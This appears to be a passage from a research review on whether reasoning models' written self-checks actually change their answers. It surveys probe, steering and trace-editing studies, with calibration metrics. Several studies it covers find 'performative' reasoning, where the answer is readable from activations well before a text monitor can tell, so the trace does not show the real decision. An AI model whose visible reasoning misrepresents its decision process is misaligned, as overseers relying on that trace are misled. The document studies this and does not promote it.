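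The researchers avoided this problem by asking the model every question again, whether or not the first attempt was going badly, with an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy on MATH500 rose by 8.41 points, from 32.2% to 40.6%. But the published counts imply that the second attempt corrected about 23% of the wrong answers and made about 23% of the right ones wrong. Accuracy rose because the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that was right 80% of the time would lose almost 14 points. On crosswords, corrections and new errors nearly canceled out, and accuracy rose by only 0.45 points.

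### What reasoning training amplifies

Checks and changes of approach are only two of the things a trace may contain. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) asked which behaviors go with correct answers, and whether reasoning models show more of those behaviors than other models do. They collected 15,282 traces from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, some of which also read images. GPT-4o marked each trace for nine behaviors. For each behavior *b*, the researchers calculated its *lift*:

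Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

For example, the text-only models were right in 71.3% of traces with self-correction and 58.9% of those without it, a lift of 12.4 points. The table shows how often five of the nine behaviors occurred on MATH500 and their lift across all three text benchmarks.

| Behavior | Reasoning models (%) | Other models (%) | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
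| Self-correction | 54.6 | 12.5 | +12.4 |
| Testing alternatives | 42.8 | 12.8 | +1.0 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 43.5 | 8.1 | −13.9 |
| "Confidence calibration" | 66.1 | 67.9 | +79.6 |
| Using suitable knowledge | 78.9 | 74.4 | +80.3 |

The top three behaviors are much more common in reasoning models but have the lowest lift of the nine. The bottom two have the highest lift and are about equally common in both groups. Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that reasoning training mostly amplifies behaviors other than those most closely associated with correct answers.

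In OLMo-3, the only model family where this could be examined, self-correction was already present before RLVR. It appeared in 34.5% of traces from the version trained to imitate reasoning traces and in 1.0% from the version trained to imitate ordinary replies. This agrees with Kou and colleagues' counts of "wait" in the same model.

Lift is hard to interpret for self-correction, because a model can only correct itself after making a mistake, and it makes more mistakes on hard problems. To allow for this, Nyandwi and colleagues had Qwen3-4B attempt each of 250 MATH500 problems eight times and compared attempts at the same problem. Attempts with self-correction were right more often than attempts without it, by 27 percentage points in the reasoning version and 8 points in the ordinary version. Expressing uncertainty made no difference in the reasoning version. The self-correction results are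 the most favorable in any of these studies, but they come from one small model on one benchmark.

These results seem to conflict with the negative result for shifts in math, which also came from comparing attempts at the same problem. This is probably partly because the two studies counted different events, and correcting a claim is usually a smaller step than giving up on an approach. The models also differed greatly in ability. Qwen3-4B's reasoning version solves most of the problems, whereas a model that solves a third of them may have no better approach to turn to when it gives up on one.

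The lift of "confidence calibration" is probably inflated. GPT-4o, which was given the correct answer, marked this behavior when a trace's expressed certainty matched the strength of its reasoning. It marked the behavior in 84.7% of the text-only models' right traces but in only 0.6% of their wrong ones. A well-calibrated model should often be wrong when it expresses uncertainty, so many more of the wrong traces should have had the label. GPT-4o seems to have labeled traces as overconfident because their answers were wrong. Nyandwi and colleagues point out that it rarely marked calibration in lucky guesses, where the answer was right but the reasoning was not. This suggests that the label reflects the quality of the reasoning as well as the answer, but GPT-4o made both judgments with access to the correct answer. That access may have influenced the self-correction labels too, if GPT-4o was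 more likely to label a change as a correction when it led to the right result.

The researchers also ran a prompting test that doesn't depend on these labels. When they told the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2% on MATH500 and from 58.4% to 46.3% on harder math questions. When they told it to match its confidence to its reasoning, choose a suitable framework and notice missing information, accuracy rose to 90.6% and 62.0%. Each prompt changed several things at once, so the cause of the gain is unclear, but the doubt prompt shows that expressing more doubt can make a model worse at math.

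### The habit on other tasks

Nyandwi and colleagues used two text benchmarks besides MATH500. MMLU-Pro has exam questions in 14 fields, and many of the questions depend on knowledge. LogiQA2 has questions about the logic of short arguments. They also calculated a *recovery rate*, the share of traces that reached the right answer, counting only traces in which GPT-4o had marked at least one failure, such as a factual error or an invalid inference. Each cell gives the figure for reasoning models first, then for the other models.

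| Benchmark | Self-correction (%) | Recovery rate (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 / 12.5 | 40.8 / 17.8 | 81.4 / 74.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 44.5 / 7.1 | 16.8 / 6.3 | 51.4 / 51.5 |
| LogiQA2 | 21.5 / 3.3 | 11.1 / 24.5 | 54.1 / 58.4 |

The reasoning models corrected themselves on all three benchmarks but were more accurate than the other models only in math. On MMLU-Pro, they corrected themselves almost as often as in math, but they recovered from failures much less often and were no more accurate than the other models. On LogiQA2, they corrected themselves over six times as often as the other models but were less accurate.

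The comparison has some weaknesses. The reasoning models had training besides math and code, and some had no counterpart from the same family among the other models. The recovery rate also includes lucky guesses, so a high rate doesn't always mean the model found its mistake. Both benchmarks have answer keys, so neither tests open-ended work.

The CogTest benchmark, from *Towards Understanding the Cognitive Habits of Large Reasoning Models* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2025), also covers everyday tasks. It is based on a list of 16 habits of successful human problem-solvers and uses 25 tasks to test for each habit. Dong, Fu and colleagues examined traces from 13 reasoning models and three ordinary models instructed to reason first. To count a habit as present, GPT-4.1-mini had to quote a sentence from the trace that displayed it.

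"Thinking about thinking", the habit on the list closest to self-checking, was much more common in reasoning models than in ordinary ones. Other habits appeared on tasks that called for them. For example, when asked to reply to a student who had stopped coming to sessions because they were "dealing with a lot", DeepSeek-R1 planned to acknowledge the student's situation without prying. Dong and colleagues conclude that reasoning models adapt their habits to the task.

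Their design can't show whether checking carries over, because they tested each habit only on tasks meant to bring it out, with math problems for thinking habits and other tasks for the rest. The main benchmark therefore doesn't compare how often a model checks itself in math with how often it does so in an email.

In a separate test, they did look for all 16 habits in the same traces, using 200 requests for harmful content. "Thinking about thinking" appeared in 72.5% of DeepSeek-R1's harmful responses and 33.3% of its harmless ones. If these figures are right, reflection is fairly common even when the model is deciding whether to help someone do harm, and it doesn't reliably lead to a refusal. But 72.5% of the reported 30 harmful responses is not a whole number, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A trace that works out a harmful answer is also likely to be longer than one that ends in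 a refusal, which gives any habit more chances to appear.

### An open-ended writing task

None of these studies measured whether a check improved open-ended work. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) came closer by asking models to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A valid new question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it could not copy a question from the published tests. The task was open-ended because many different questions could satisfy these rules, but graders could still tell whether a response broke one.

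The study tested eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Each model had only eight sessions and had to write four questions in each, for a total of 64 sessions and 256 questions. In half of the sessions the model had to invent its questions, and in the other half it could adapt existing trick questions from outside the test. Three language models graded the results, and a question failed if any of them found that it broke a rule. Their verdicts agreed only moderately with those of human graders.

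After the first attempt, the model was told which of its questions had failed. It explained what had gone wrong, wrote advice for itself and tried again using it. The table shows the share of valid questions before and after, averaged over retries with several forms of advice and a retry with none. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Task | Valid at first (%) | Valid after second attempt (%) | Failed questions replaced by valid ones (%) |
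|---|---|---|---|
| Invent questions | 17.2 | 28.1 | 13 |
| Adapt existing questions | 28.9 | 60.2 | 44 |
| Both | 23.0 | 44.1 | 27 |

The share of valid questions nearly doubled, but a gain was almost inevitable because the models were told which answers to leave alone, as in the early self-correction studies that Huang and colleagues criticized. Overall, second attempts succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 23% for first attempts, so most of the gain could have come from simply trying again. Reflection may have helped more when the models adapted existing questions. When they invented questions, second attempts succeeded less often than first attempts, possibly because the weaker models had more failures to retry.

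The form of reflection also mattered little. A plain retry did about as well as advice in the form of keywords or instructions. Asking the model to explain its failure did somewhat better on average, but the advantage was not statistically significant for six of the eight models.

Weatherhead and colleagues report that 85% of 567 failed second attempts repeated the first attempt's kind of failure. A few kinds of failure were so common that about 75% would have matched by chance. The difference of roughly 11 points is statistically clear, but it is a much weaker result than the 85% suggests.

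The five models marketed for reasoning improved about as much as the other three, with each group gaining an average of about 22 points based on the published pass rates. Weatherhead and colleagues' statistical comparison, which used a different measure of improvement, put the reasoning models slightly behind. With so few models and sessions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction. The procedure required the models to reflect between attempts, so the experiment doesn't measure how well they check themselves unprompted.

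A check can fail even when a model has the knowledge it needs. In one trace, OpenAI's o4-mini considered a riddle about lily pads that multiply across a lake and mentioned the rule against copying. It then wrongly concluded that the riddle was not one of the test's standard questions. After the question failed, o4-mini justified the same choice and submitted the riddle again. According to Weatherhead and colleagues, models can list the test's original questions when asked. If o4-mini had listed them and compared the riddle with each one, it would probably have found the match.

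## Experiments that test whether the checking is performative

Most written checks leave the answer unchanged, and reading them doesn't reveal whether they affected it. When a model writes "let me double-check", repeats a calculation and keeps its answer, the check may have stopped it from switching to a wrong one. The model may instead have had enough support for its answer without the check. Or the check may be *performative*, meaning that it reads as checking but has no influence on the answer. A check just before a change of answer is ambiguous too, because the model may have switched answers internally before it wrote "wait".

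Researchers have to alter the trace or look inside the model to tell these cases apart. The table shows four ways to do this for solution A of the square-root problem, in which the model tested the roots 3 and −2 by substitution and dropped −2.

| Method | Applied to solution A | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short and force an answer | Stop before the substitution and see whether the model answers 3 or 1 | A model may use a check that it doesn't need |
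| Read the coming answer from activations | See whether 3 is already readable before the substitution | The model may not rely on information that a researcher can read |
| Alter a step | Make −2 appear to pass the test and see whether the answer becomes 1 | Other steps may make up for the altered one |
| Suppress an internal signal | Remove the signal that precedes "let me double-check" and see whether the answer changes | The model may check in other words |

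*Activations* are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict something from them, such as the answer the model will eventually give. To find the pattern of activations associated with a behavior, researchers often take the average activations in passages that show the behavior and subtract the average in passages that don't. They call the difference a *direction*. *Steering* means adding the direction to the model's activations to encourage the behavior, or subtracting it to discourage the behavior.

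### Answers that are readable early

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tracked when DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b settled on their answers to multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from a corrected version of MMLU, a 57-subject exam that mostly tests recall. Others came from GPQA-Diamond, whose questions are harder and usually take several steps of reasoning. At many points in each reasoning trace, the researchers used a probe to predict the final answer from the model's activations. They also cut the trace off at these points and forced the model to answer. A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the same partial text and either named the answer the model seemed to be heading for or replied that it was too early to tell.

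To compare these predictions, Boppana and colleagues calculated a performativity rate, the average difference between the slopes of two accuracy curves over a trace. One curve shows how often the probe (or the forced answer) matches the final answer, and the other shows how often the monitor does. The rate is near zero when the answer becomes readable from the text and the activations at the same pace, and high when it is readable from the activations early but from the text only later.

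| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On MMLU, the answers could often be read from the activations long before the text revealed them. On GPQA-Diamond, R1's text revealed answers about as early as its activations did. The contrast was smaller for gpt-oss-120b, whose rate on GPQA-Diamond was about half its rate on MMLU. The probes were trained only on MMLU and were less accurate on GPQA-Diamond, so they may have missed some early answers there. But forced answers, which need no training, gave nearly the same result.

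On an MMLU question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe predicted R1's eventual answer with over 90% confidence from the start, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python 3, by contrast, R1 first leaned toward the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 brought up the differences between the two versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed. So a model can sometimes correct a remembered fact by recalling another one.

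Such corrections don't seem to add much on MMLU overall. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's prediction as the answer. This saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of R1's accuracy. The text they cut, including any checks in it, therefore accounted for only about 3% of R1's accuracy.

The performativity rate may exaggerate how misleading the text is. Boppana and colleagues told the monitor not to guess while a trace was still comparing options, so a trace that neutrally reviews four options and then picks one will look performative by this measure, even if it never expresses doubt.

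MMLU questions are also easier than GPQA questions and depend more on recall, so either difference could explain the contrast. Results from smaller models suggest that difficulty matters. On the same MMLU questions, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the trace. R1's traces about obscure facts that it recalls only partly might therefore look more like its GPQA traces.

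### Whether "wait" goes with doubt

Boppana and colleagues tested whether models check less when they are certain, as they should if checking is more than a habit. They used Gemini to mark three kinds of turning point in the MMLU traces: backtracks, sudden realizations and reconsiderations. In 215 of R1's 522 traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. These traces contained 0.020 turning points per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For gpt-oss-120b, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

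A twofold difference is weaker than Boppana and colleagues' description of turning points as occurring "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. Their figures imply that about 15% of R1's turning points, and about 10% of those from gpt-oss-120b, came from traces in which the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. The other traces didn't necessarily contain large shifts either, since a single dip below 90% put a trace in that group. Still, the difference is evidence that checking responds to doubt to some extent, though the difference may largely arise because harder questions produce both more doubt and more checking.

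The results for individual steps were mixed. Boppana and colleagues looked for jumps of at least 20 percentage points in the probability of the leading answer, and for turning points within the next ten steps. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a jump as in other stretches of text, but jumps were hardly more common after reconsiderations. This suggests that R1 often writes "wait" after the change has already happened. But on GPQA-Diamond, the pattern disappeared for R1, and turning points from gpt-oss-120b were less common after a jump. The results also depended heavily on the minimum jump size and the number of steps searched. A particular "wait" is therefore a poor guide to when the model's answer changed, although many second looks in a trace are a sign of uncertainty about the question.

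### Measuring the effect of a single check

In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much individual steps affect a model's answer. The effect of a check is hard to measure because a check usually repeats what the model has already worked out. If the earlier steps and the check both lead to 3, altering the check may not change the answer, since the model can still rely on the earlier steps. So they tested each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those earlier steps altered.

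Let C be the earlier steps, s the step in question and y the model's final answer. C′ and s′ are the altered versions. The two tests are

necessity = P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)

sufficiency = P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)

The *True-Thinking Score* is the average of their absolute values:

TTS = (|necessity| + |sufficiency|) / 2

For example, suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.95 when the earlier working and the check are both intact, and 0.94 when only the check is altered. Necessity is 0.01, which on its own would suggest that the check does nothing. With the earlier working altered, the probability might be 0.60 if the check is intact and 0.10 if the check is altered too. Sufficiency is then 0.50 and the score is 0.255. The model did use the check, but it had another route to the same answer.

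Zhao and colleagues changed the numbers in reasoning steps by up to 3 and deleted steps that had no numbers. In AIME traces from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, steps scored about 0.03 on average, and only 2.3% scored above 0.7. About 12% of this model's self-verification steps scored below 0.005, as did 21% of those from Nvidia's smaller Nemotron model. In one trace, a model calculated that the side of an octagon was about 4.14 inches, wrote "Wait", recalculated with more digits of √2 and got 4.14 again. Each step of this check scored below 0.005.

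The share of checks that count as decorative depends on the cutoff. The 0.005 threshold is strict, and Zhao and colleagues found signs that models also disregard steps scoring up to about 0.03, so the share may be well above 12%. But most steps, including ordinary calculations, had low scores, so low scores aren't specific to checking. *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)* (2026) used a different measure and also found that some parts of a trace matter much more than others. On 355 of 500 math problems, the selected segments had a larger effect than matched random ones.

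The score also misses how a check affects what the model writes next. Zhao and colleagues forced the model to answer immediately after each step, so the score measures only whether the model uses what that step contains. A step such as "let me test this root" would score near zero, even if it led the model to write the substitution that exposes the error.

### Making a model heed its own check

Zhao and colleagues also found models ignoring correct checks. They chose checks with very low scores and altered the numbers in the preceding steps, so that the model gave a wrong answer even though the check still contained correct working. They then steered the model as it processed the check, using the difference between its activations on high-scoring steps and on steps that scored zero. Steering at the most effective layer corrected about half of the wrong answers.

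A related experiment suggests that this result didn't come just from disturbing the model. On problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, steering the Qwen model made it follow a step it had been ignoring. This happened in 55.0% of cases, compared with 4.0% when the steering used a random direction of the same size. The effect was weaker in a Llama model, at 17.6% compared with 3.5%. In terms of the four parts of a check, these models had carried out the test correctly but hadn't used the result to revise their answer.

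Steering with the direction from math problems also influenced whether the model used a reasoning step on CommonsenseQA. Zhao and colleagues tested this after having GPT-5 alter the steps, for example by changing "bookstores" to "train stations" in an explanation of where people find magazines. Models may therefore have a general mechanism for using or ignoring what they have written. If so, training that strengthened it in math could also help elsewhere, but this experiment didn't compare models before and after such training.

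### Steps chosen because nothing changed

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, examined nine open models on seven benchmarks. At each step, they read the probability of the correct answer from the model's activations and counted the model as committed if that probability was above 0.3. They also checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text so far. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. They called a mismatched step "confabulated" if the probability had changed by less than 0.02 since the previous step, which was true of 58.0% of the mismatches they recorded.

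They then examined 1,704 confabulated steps in 314 traces and found that the model never changed its answer during any of them. They argue that at least some of the answers should have changed if the model was really verifying its work in these steps.

This result follows largely from how the steps were selected. A check that overturned an answer would normally move the probability by much more than 0.02, so the step would not have counted as confabulated. Small changes could in principle have added up over several steps, but it is not surprising that no answers changed. Like the counts of confirmatory checks, the result can't distinguish vacuous checks from successful ones.

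The 61.9% average is also hard to interpret. On MMLU-Pro, agreement was 19.3% for Qwen2.5-14B and 89.7% for Qwen2.5-32B, a strange difference between two models of the same family. The method may explain part of this difference, because a multiple-choice answer can appear in the text while the model is just listing the options.

Li and colleagues' other tests are more informative. In one, they cut traces at a confabulated step and forced an answer. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than after a cut at a random step, and 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away. However, they had chosen the confabulated step where the correct answer was most probable, which favors that cut. The advantage over nearby cuts was 8.0 points on a set of logic puzzles and 4.5 on MMLU-Pro, but there was none on MATH500 or GPQA-Diamond. This pattern roughly matches the contrast between easy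 and hard questions in *Reasoning Theater*.

In another test, they replaced one confabulated step with text of the same length from a different problem and left the rest of the trace intact. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant, compared with about 2 points when they replaced a nearby or random step. They conclude that the model ignores the content of confabulated steps. But the earlier working was still there, so the result would be the same if the model had read the check but didn't need it. Only a test that also alters the earlier working, like Zhao and colleagues' sufficiency test, could distinguish between these explanations.

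Adding a check can change answers. Li and colleagues appended "Wait, let me verify each step..." to finished traces and let the models continue. Average accuracy rose by 20.0 points for Qwen3.5-9B, 9.6 for a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, 3.2 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.7 for Gemma 3 27B. Some of these gains may come from formatting. Llama's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 0% to 40%, but guessing among four options should give about 25%, so its original answers were probably often missing or unreadable. The same prompt lowered Llama's accuracy on a set of logic problems from 87.5% to 65.0%.

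### Suppressing the signal behind backtracking

*Backtracking is Decorative* (2026) tested whether models need to interrupt themselves. The experiment suppressed the internal signal that leads a model to write "Wait" or "Actually" and try a different approach. In several model families, and on both math and non-math reasoning, backtracking fell by about half but accuracy stayed the same.

They also traced the mechanism in one model and found four parts: a sensor, an evaluator, a gate and an actuator. The evaluator tracks whether the current line of reasoning is correct. The gate combines its signal with the sensor's, and the actuator then produces the word "wait". The change of course was already determined before the model wrote the word. Reinforcement learning added the gate, while the other three parts were already present in the base model.

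Two other studies fit parts of this account. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a direction in the base model Llama-3.1-8B that triggered backtracking in a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The same direction didn't trigger backtracking in the base model, so distillation apparently gave an existing signal a new use. *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* reports that probes predict the start of backtracking better than features of the text do, which is expected if the decision to backtrack comes before the word that signals it.

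This mechanism matters for transfer because it separates the habit of checking from the skill of judging correctness. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the model to act on a judgment it could already make. The gate could also explain why OLMo-3 became better at writing "wait" after planted errors in Kou and colleagues' test. A better connection between the evaluator and the word would have that effect, even if the evaluator hadn't improved.

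If RLVR generally works this way, a model could carry its checking habit into history or medicine, but its checks would be only as good as its existing sense of what is correct there, which may be weak for an obscure date. The habit may also change in a new domain, because the way the gate combined its two inputs depended on the domain. But the evidence for the full mechanism comes from a single model, and other training methods may improve the evaluator as well.

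Backtracking may still be useful even though accuracy didn't change. Half of it remained, possibly including the most useful instances. In Long and colleagues' experiment, blocking every recheck lowered accuracy somewhat, but blocking only the ones likely to be unnecessary made little difference. A small loss is also hard to detect. If all backtracking added two points of accuracy, removing a random half would lower accuracy by one point. The score of a model that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of about 1.8 points on 500 questions, so a one-point loss could easily go unnoticed. Models can also check without interrupting the solution, for example by substituting a root back into the equation as an ordinary step.

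### Doubt that doesn't improve the answer

*Backtracking is Decorative* is compatible with *Reasoning Theater*, where Boppana and colleagues treat turning points as signs of real uncertainty. Doubt can cause a model to write "wait" even if writing it rarely improves the answer.

*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this explanation. The researchers asked models how confident they were after each answer they proposed, and used the replies to find a direction for confidence. Steering along this direction changed the models' stated confidence. It also changed how likely they were to backtrack, about as effectively as steering along a direction derived from examples of backtracking. When the researchers applied the steering from the start of a response, traces became shorter and accuracy stayed about the same. This makes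 sense because the extra deliberation rarely produced a different answer. Across three models with 32 billion parameters, traces proposed an answer about eight times on average, but about 87% of traces contained only one distinct answer.

Models can also revise their answers without writing out a check. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examined models that reason through a series of internal states instead of text. On 32% of multiple-choice questions, the model favored one answer for at least three steps before switching to a different final answer. In 72% of these switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. About half of the switches ended at the right answer. Accuracy was higher on questions with a switch, although that doesn't prove that switching caused the improvement.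 A trace that lacks "wait" is therefore only weak evidence that the model didn't reconsider.

### Recognizing an error without recovering from it

A model can also recognize bad reasoning when asked about it, but follow that reasoning when it appears in its own trace. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds of unhelpful thought: uninformative rambling, thoughts irrelevant to the question, thoughts that answer a slightly different question, and thoughts that lead to a wrong answer. Models identified most of them as unhelpful, but performed significantly worse when the same thoughts were inserted into their reasoning. Models tended to continue an irrelevant line of thought instead of returning to the question.

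Larger models were often no better than smaller ones at recovering from inserted thoughts. They did worse when the thoughts were short and irrelevant, even when instructed to reevaluate their reasoning. The smallest models were also the least distracted by thoughts that encouraged a harmful response.

These results suggest that a model may be able to recognize an error but still not check for it or act on it. A test that asks a model to judge finished reasoning may therefore overestimate how well it will check its own work. Inserted thoughts are unusual errors, though, and a model may respond differently to its own mistakes, which are usually relevant to the question and harder to spot. Training may also improve recovery, since Chen and colleagues' models recovered from inserted mistakes far more often after learning to judge solutions.

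### Tests without an answer key

Nearly all of these experiments use questions with answer keys, mostly math problems and multiple-choice exams, which limits what they can show about unverifiable tasks. But some of the methods don't need a key. Boppana and colleagues' probe predicts the answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct, and the True-Thinking Score measures how much a step affects that answer.

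Researchers could give a model a moral dilemma with a fixed set of options and test whether its verdict is readable before it starts to deliberate. They could also alter a consideration in the trace and see whether the verdict changes. Altering the trace would be more informative than reading the rationale, which can change while the verdict stays the same. It would show whether deliberation influences the verdict, but not whether deliberation improves it.

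Checks are harder to test in essays because there is no single answer for a probe to predict, and a check may affect only one sentence. Researchers could instead copy a trace up to the point where a check begins, suppress the check in one copy, let the model finish both, and have readers compare the essays blind. Two essays continued from the same point would differ somewhat by chance, so the experiment would need many pairs for each prompt.

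## Stated confidence and accuracy on factual questions

A self-check on a factual question can work even when it doesn't correct the answer. For example, a model may lower its confidence in a wrong date without being able to give the right one. Counting corrected answers would miss this, so researchers also ask models to state a confidence between 0 and 100% with each answer. If the check works, confidence should fall more for wrong answers than for right ones.

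### Three ways to score confidence

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far stated confidence is from actual accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 80–90%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right. With n answers in total and n_b of them in bin b,

ECE = sum over bins of (n_b / n) × |accuracy in b − average confidence in b|

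The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. If c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

Brier score = average of (c − z)²

Zero is the best possible value for both. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect score is 1, and a model whose stated confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are right scores 0.5.

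Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence in 60 answers, of which 70% are right, and 60% confidence in the other 40, of which half are right. Then

ECE = 0.6 × |0.7 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.5 − 0.6| = 0.16

Brier score = (42 × 0.1² + 18 × 0.9² + 20 × 0.4² + 20 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.254

The model gave 62 right answers and 38 wrong ones, which make 2,356 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 840 pairs, and the two are tied in 1,156. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (840 + 578) / 2,356, or 0.60.

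The table shows what would happen if the model gave the same answers but stated its confidence differently.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60% | 0.16 | 0.254 | 0.60 |
| 62% every time | 0 | 0.236 | 0.50 |
| 70% or 50% | 0 | 0.226 | 0.60 |

A model that states 62% confidence in every answer has no calibration error if 62% of its answers are right, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. Its Brier score is still better than the original model's. Of the three metrics, AUROC therefore comes closest to measuring checking skill, while ECE measures calibration and the Brier score mixes the two. All three compare stated confidence with whether the answer was correct, whereas the "confidence calibration" label in Nyandwi and colleagues' study depended on GPT-4o's rating of a trace.

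ECE also depends heavily on how hard the questions are. A model that always states 95% has an ECE of 0.05 on a test where it is right 90% of the time and 0.60 on a test where it is right 35% of the time. When confidence is too high in every bin, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so it falls if the answers improve and stated confidence stays the same.

### Overconfidence on five benchmarks

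In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four reasoning models, all since replaced by newer ones: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. Their benchmarks included ARC-Challenge, which contains school science questions, and SimpleQA, which contains short factual questions such as who received a particular award in 2010. To make SimpleQA hard, its creators kept only questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly at least once.

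| Benchmark | Accuracy | Calibration | Effect of longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | above 90% | good | little change |
| MMLU (five subjects) | above 90% | good | little change |
| StrategyQA | roughly 10–20 points lower | poor | little change |
| GPQA | roughly 10–20 points lower | poor | accuracy rose and ECE fell |
| SimpleQA | below 40% | poor | accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose more |

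On the three harder benchmarks, the models usually stated more than 85% confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) tended to be higher on benchmarks where accuracy was lower. The correlation between the two was −1 for Gemini and −0.69 for Claude. We would expect this pattern if the models state similar confidence on easy and hard questions, but each correlation is based on only five benchmarks. Claude was the best calibrated overall.

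The preprint and the version published in 2026 report the same results and contain the same contradiction. Both introductions describe reasoning models as well calibrated on knowledge retrieval, but the results show poor calibration on SimpleQA, the only one of the five benchmarks that tests recall almost exclusively. The results are more reliable than the introductions' description, which fits ARC-Challenge and MMLU because the models are right so often on those benchmarks that high confidence is usually justified.

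### When longer reasoning raises confidence

Mei and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning for Claude and o3-mini. On GPQA, increasing reasoning from low to high raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered expected calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, the additional reasoning made the models more confident but only slightly more accurate.

They also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning. Accuracy on these questions is zero by definition, so ECE equals the model's average confidence in its wrong answers. From low to high reasoning, ECE rose by seven percentage points for o3-mini and two for Claude, even though the models had more opportunity to notice their mistakes.

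This shows that longer reasoning can't be relied on to lower models' confidence in wrong answers. It doesn't quite show that the additional reasoning made the models worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, because confidence in right answers may have risen too, perhaps by more, and Mei and colleagues did not report AUROC.

### Math skill that does not carry over to facts

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) did report AUROC in *Thinking Out Loud*, for models at different stages of training. Among the 32-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is an ordinary model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is from the same family but was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and Skywork-OR1-32B is that distilled model after further reinforcement learning on math. The table compares them on SimpleQA and on 60 AIME problems, which each model attempted five times.

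| Model | AIME ECE | AIME AUROC | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.752 | 0.695 | 0.623 | 0.615 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.240 | 0.813 | 0.702 | 0.611 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 0.183 | 0.928 | 0.624 | 0.615 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.570 | 0.798 | 0.515 | 0.695 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.136 | 0.942 | 0.324 | 0.705 |

The reasoning models were much better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones on math, but hardly better on SimpleQA, where AUROC stayed within 0.004 across the three Qwen-based models and rose by only 0.010 from DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1.

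The distilled model and Skywork differ in training only by reinforcement learning on math, so comparing them is a nearly ideal test of transfer. Skywork's ECE on SimpleQA was 0.078 lower even though its accuracy was also slightly lower (6.8%, compared with 7.3%), so the improvement must have come from stating lower confidence. But its confidence fell about as much on right answers as on wrong ones, so AUROC didn't improve. Reinforcement learning on code had a similar but smaller effect on the ECE of a 14-billion-parameter model, which fell from 0.719 to 0.705 on SimpleQA, while AUROC rose from 0.613 to 0.632.

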